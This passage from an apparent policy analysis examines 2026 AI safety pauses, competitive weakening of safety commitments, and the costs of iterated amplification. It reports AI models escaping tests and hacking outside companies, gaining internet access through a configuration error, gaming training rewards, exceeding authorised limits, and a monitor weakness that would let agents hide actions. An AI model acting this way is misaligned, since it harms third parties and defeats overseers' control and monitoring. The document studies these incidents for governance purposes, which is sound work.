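Dai's warning comes true only if the scheme leads developers to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited. Suppose unrestricted training of some very capable model has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers know this, so there is only a 10% chance that any of them will try it, and the overall risk is 5%. Iterated amplification reduces the danger of training the model to 10%, but now there is an 80% chance that someone goes ahead. The overall risk rises to 8%, even though the method is safer. Stronger competition makes this outcome less likely, because more developers would have gone ahead anyway,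 and their switching to the safer method reduces the risk.

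## What have developers done when safety cost them time or capability?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training for safety reasons, each time for between 11 days and several weeks. In November, Anthropic also postponed work on its next flagship model by at least six weeks. But each company's policy lets it do less for safety if its rivals do less.

### Promises with rivals in mind

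Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

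Anthropic's stated reason resembles the argument that competition makes developers abandon safe methods. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

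Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The expectation of competition was enough to weaken the promise. The company still makes some promises that depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
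| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt for about the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. None of these promises requires a delay when several companies have such models and one of them can't show that its model is safe. The pressure to cut corners is probably strongest in that situation.

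If a rival showed that iterated amplification made its models much safer, Anthropic's promise to match a better safety measure would probably apply, since the overhead should be similar for both companies. Anthropic would then have to try to adopt the scheme but would not have to accept a delay, and delay may be a large part of the overhead.

Anthropic softened the change in April. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. Anthropic described this addition as mostly a clarification, and considering a pause is a much weaker commitment than promising one.

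In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it lower the protections it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must also judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

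This makes more sense for misuse than for misaligned AI. If a rival has already released an unprotected model that helps people attack computer networks, attackers can use that one, so a second adds little danger. But a rival's misaligned model doesn't make OpenAI's own less likely to cause harm. Iterated amplification is meant to prevent misalignment, so a careless rival would be a poor reason to give it up under this clause. However, OpenAI makes that judgment itself. Its two main posts about the delays to GPT-6 Astra don't mention the clause, and both describe the company tightening its requirements.

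### What the companies stopped

| Start, in 2026 | Company | Trigger | What it stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Flawed training tasks | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its agents hacked other companies | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Summer | Anthropic | Its models entered real computer systems during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
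| September | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | No incident | Pretraining of its next flagship | At least six weeks |

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not named the other four. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Next, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its systems. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed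 on hold until 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI also concluded that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical, so it slowed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. By 1 September, OpenAI was confident enough in its protections to prepare the release.

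OpenAI also accepted a less useful product, at least for a while. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The ordinary version refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI warned that its checks might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

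The September pause was broader but shorter. A research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted systems and found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI then resumed training without internet access. If this restriction lasts, it may set OpenAI back more than the 11-day pause did, because a model can't practise on live websites. OpenAI hasn't said how much ability it gives up.

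In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. *AI #196*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI had released a newer version, Astra 6.2, by 26 November, so users probably got an upgrade less than two months later than planned. OpenAI lost whatever it had spent on finishing the shelved model, although it may have reused much of that work.

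Anthropic's pauses began before anyone outside the company knew of an incident. In February, it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model started to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to an imagined reviewer in its code. In April, the company rebuilt its training environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A training environment consists of a task, the software in which a model attempts it, and a way of scoring the attempt. Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using.

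Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also paused their work on pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

Part of this effort probably made Anthropic's models more capable as well as safer. A model that can earn its reward by cheating learns less of the skill the task was meant to teach, so a developer who cared only about capability would also want to fix such tasks. Anthropic's freeze is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests that the company is willing to give up time or capability for safety.

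In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added software that detects attempts to escape. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

### Did rivals stop too?

The two summer pauses happened at about the same time, but the companies don't seem to have coordinated them. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. The next day, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that no formal agreement to slow down existed. Anthropic described its own pause in a post on 31 August, which Axios reported as news in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). So OpenAI probably paused without assurance that its closest rival would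 do the same, which the race argument predicts it would avoid.

However, the argument is about a danger that falls mostly on other people. A company whose models break into other businesses can lose customers, face lawsuits and attract regulators within weeks, and models that can escape also put its own computers at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had strong selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem, whatever they thought about the risk of catastrophe.

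Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving a developer enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted a warning that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last, and reported that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI.

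Anthropic's November postponement is better evidence because no incident forced it. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would begin pretraining its next flagship in January instead of November. He said Anthropic's safeguards had to improve first and that it would wait longer if they weren't good enough by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. OpenAI published a policy proposal a few hours later but doesn't appear to have matched the delay.

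Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic could also afford to wait more easily than most companies, because it had raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares 11 days earlier. But its new shareholders might dislike delays. Anthropic probably also benefited from the announcement, since Amodei used the same essay to argue for laws that would slow his rivals.

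Six weeks is still short compared with the 20 weeks that ten rounds of iterated amplification took in an earlier example.

### Sharing the cost

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow down together in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter now has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but it doesn't commit any company to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it and added that laboratories should start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

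On 12 September, Amodei took up the idea in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Two days later, experts discussed these and other new pledges in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The evaluators were an easy first step, because a company gives up far less by letting someone watch its training than by slowing it down.

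A direct agreement to slow down might also be illegal, because competition law generally restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises laboratories on reducing this risk. The risk may be why Anthropic called in August for a mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable and effective. A joint promise to use a particular safety method would probably be easier to defend than a joint promise to release models later, but it would still raise legal concerns if the method made every model more expensive.

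Government involvement could reduce the legal risk, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legal duty. Six companies promised safety controls and audits in the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". A company that broke its promise might embarrass itself, but nobody could take it to court for that.

Laws can bind companies that would rather not cooperate. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Some of the duties in these laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties, and a separate OpenAI framework covers practices that go further.

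Lawmakers who write existing practice into law can stop companies from doing less than the careful ones already do. This would do little for iterated amplification at present, since no leading developer is known to use it. Anthropic's February change also suggests that the legal minimum may end up lower if developers weaken their voluntary commitments before lawmakers copy them.

Amodei's November essay asks Congress for much more. He wants companies to assess risks before each new training run as well as before release, and regulators to be able to ban a model that is too dangerous. Independent evaluators would have the same access as employees. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists among his proposals a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own development. A law like this would give every developer time for slower training methods.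 A risk assessment before training could also cover how the developer plans to train the model, which a test of the finished model can't do.

OpenAI's leaders replied with a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Earlier in November, the company had published figures on how much the *perplexity* of its pretrained models had improved over time and suggested using this measure to pace the industry. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A shared limit on perplexity would slow pretraining for everyone, but companies could still compete through the reinforcement learning that follows. Iterated amplification would mostly replace that reinforcement learning, so a developer using amplification would still be at a disadvantage.

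Developers outside the United States might not follow American rules. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and research. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would copy them later, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computation or on automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A law requiring iterated amplification would resemble such a limit, because developers would get less capability from the same computers, though their slower progress would also leave foreign rivals less to copy.

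### A cost that never ends

The companies announced every pause in the table, and each pause had an end date or a condition for ending it. Iterated amplification would instead require a developer to give up time or capability in every training run, and customers, journalists and rivals could not easily tell whether the developer was still doing so.

The closest comparison to iterated amplification is monitoring. Since the summer, OpenAI has used other software and models to watch for dangerous behaviour whenever its most capable models train or take tests with tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models, although the figure varies a lot. If running those models takes half of a project's computation, monitoring adds 10% to the total, which is as much as Christiano hoped amplification would add. OpenAI introduced the system after a serious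 incident, and monitoring can stop the next one within minutes. The benefit of amplification would be harder to see, so OpenAI's willingness to use this much computation on monitoring is weak evidence of whether it would do the same for amplification.

A developer could also quietly use fewer human decompositions. Cutting their share from 1% of the training questions to 0.1% would save about $13.7 million in the earlier example, and the finished model might perform the same on every public test.

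Evaluators inside the company could check the records, but they would have to do so repeatedly. In October, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

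Human review can also weaken unintentionally. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each environment that the automated system flagged, and reviewers could not keep up. They sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. An overseer in iterated amplification would have a much harder job and would probably face the same pressure to keep up with the rest of the company.
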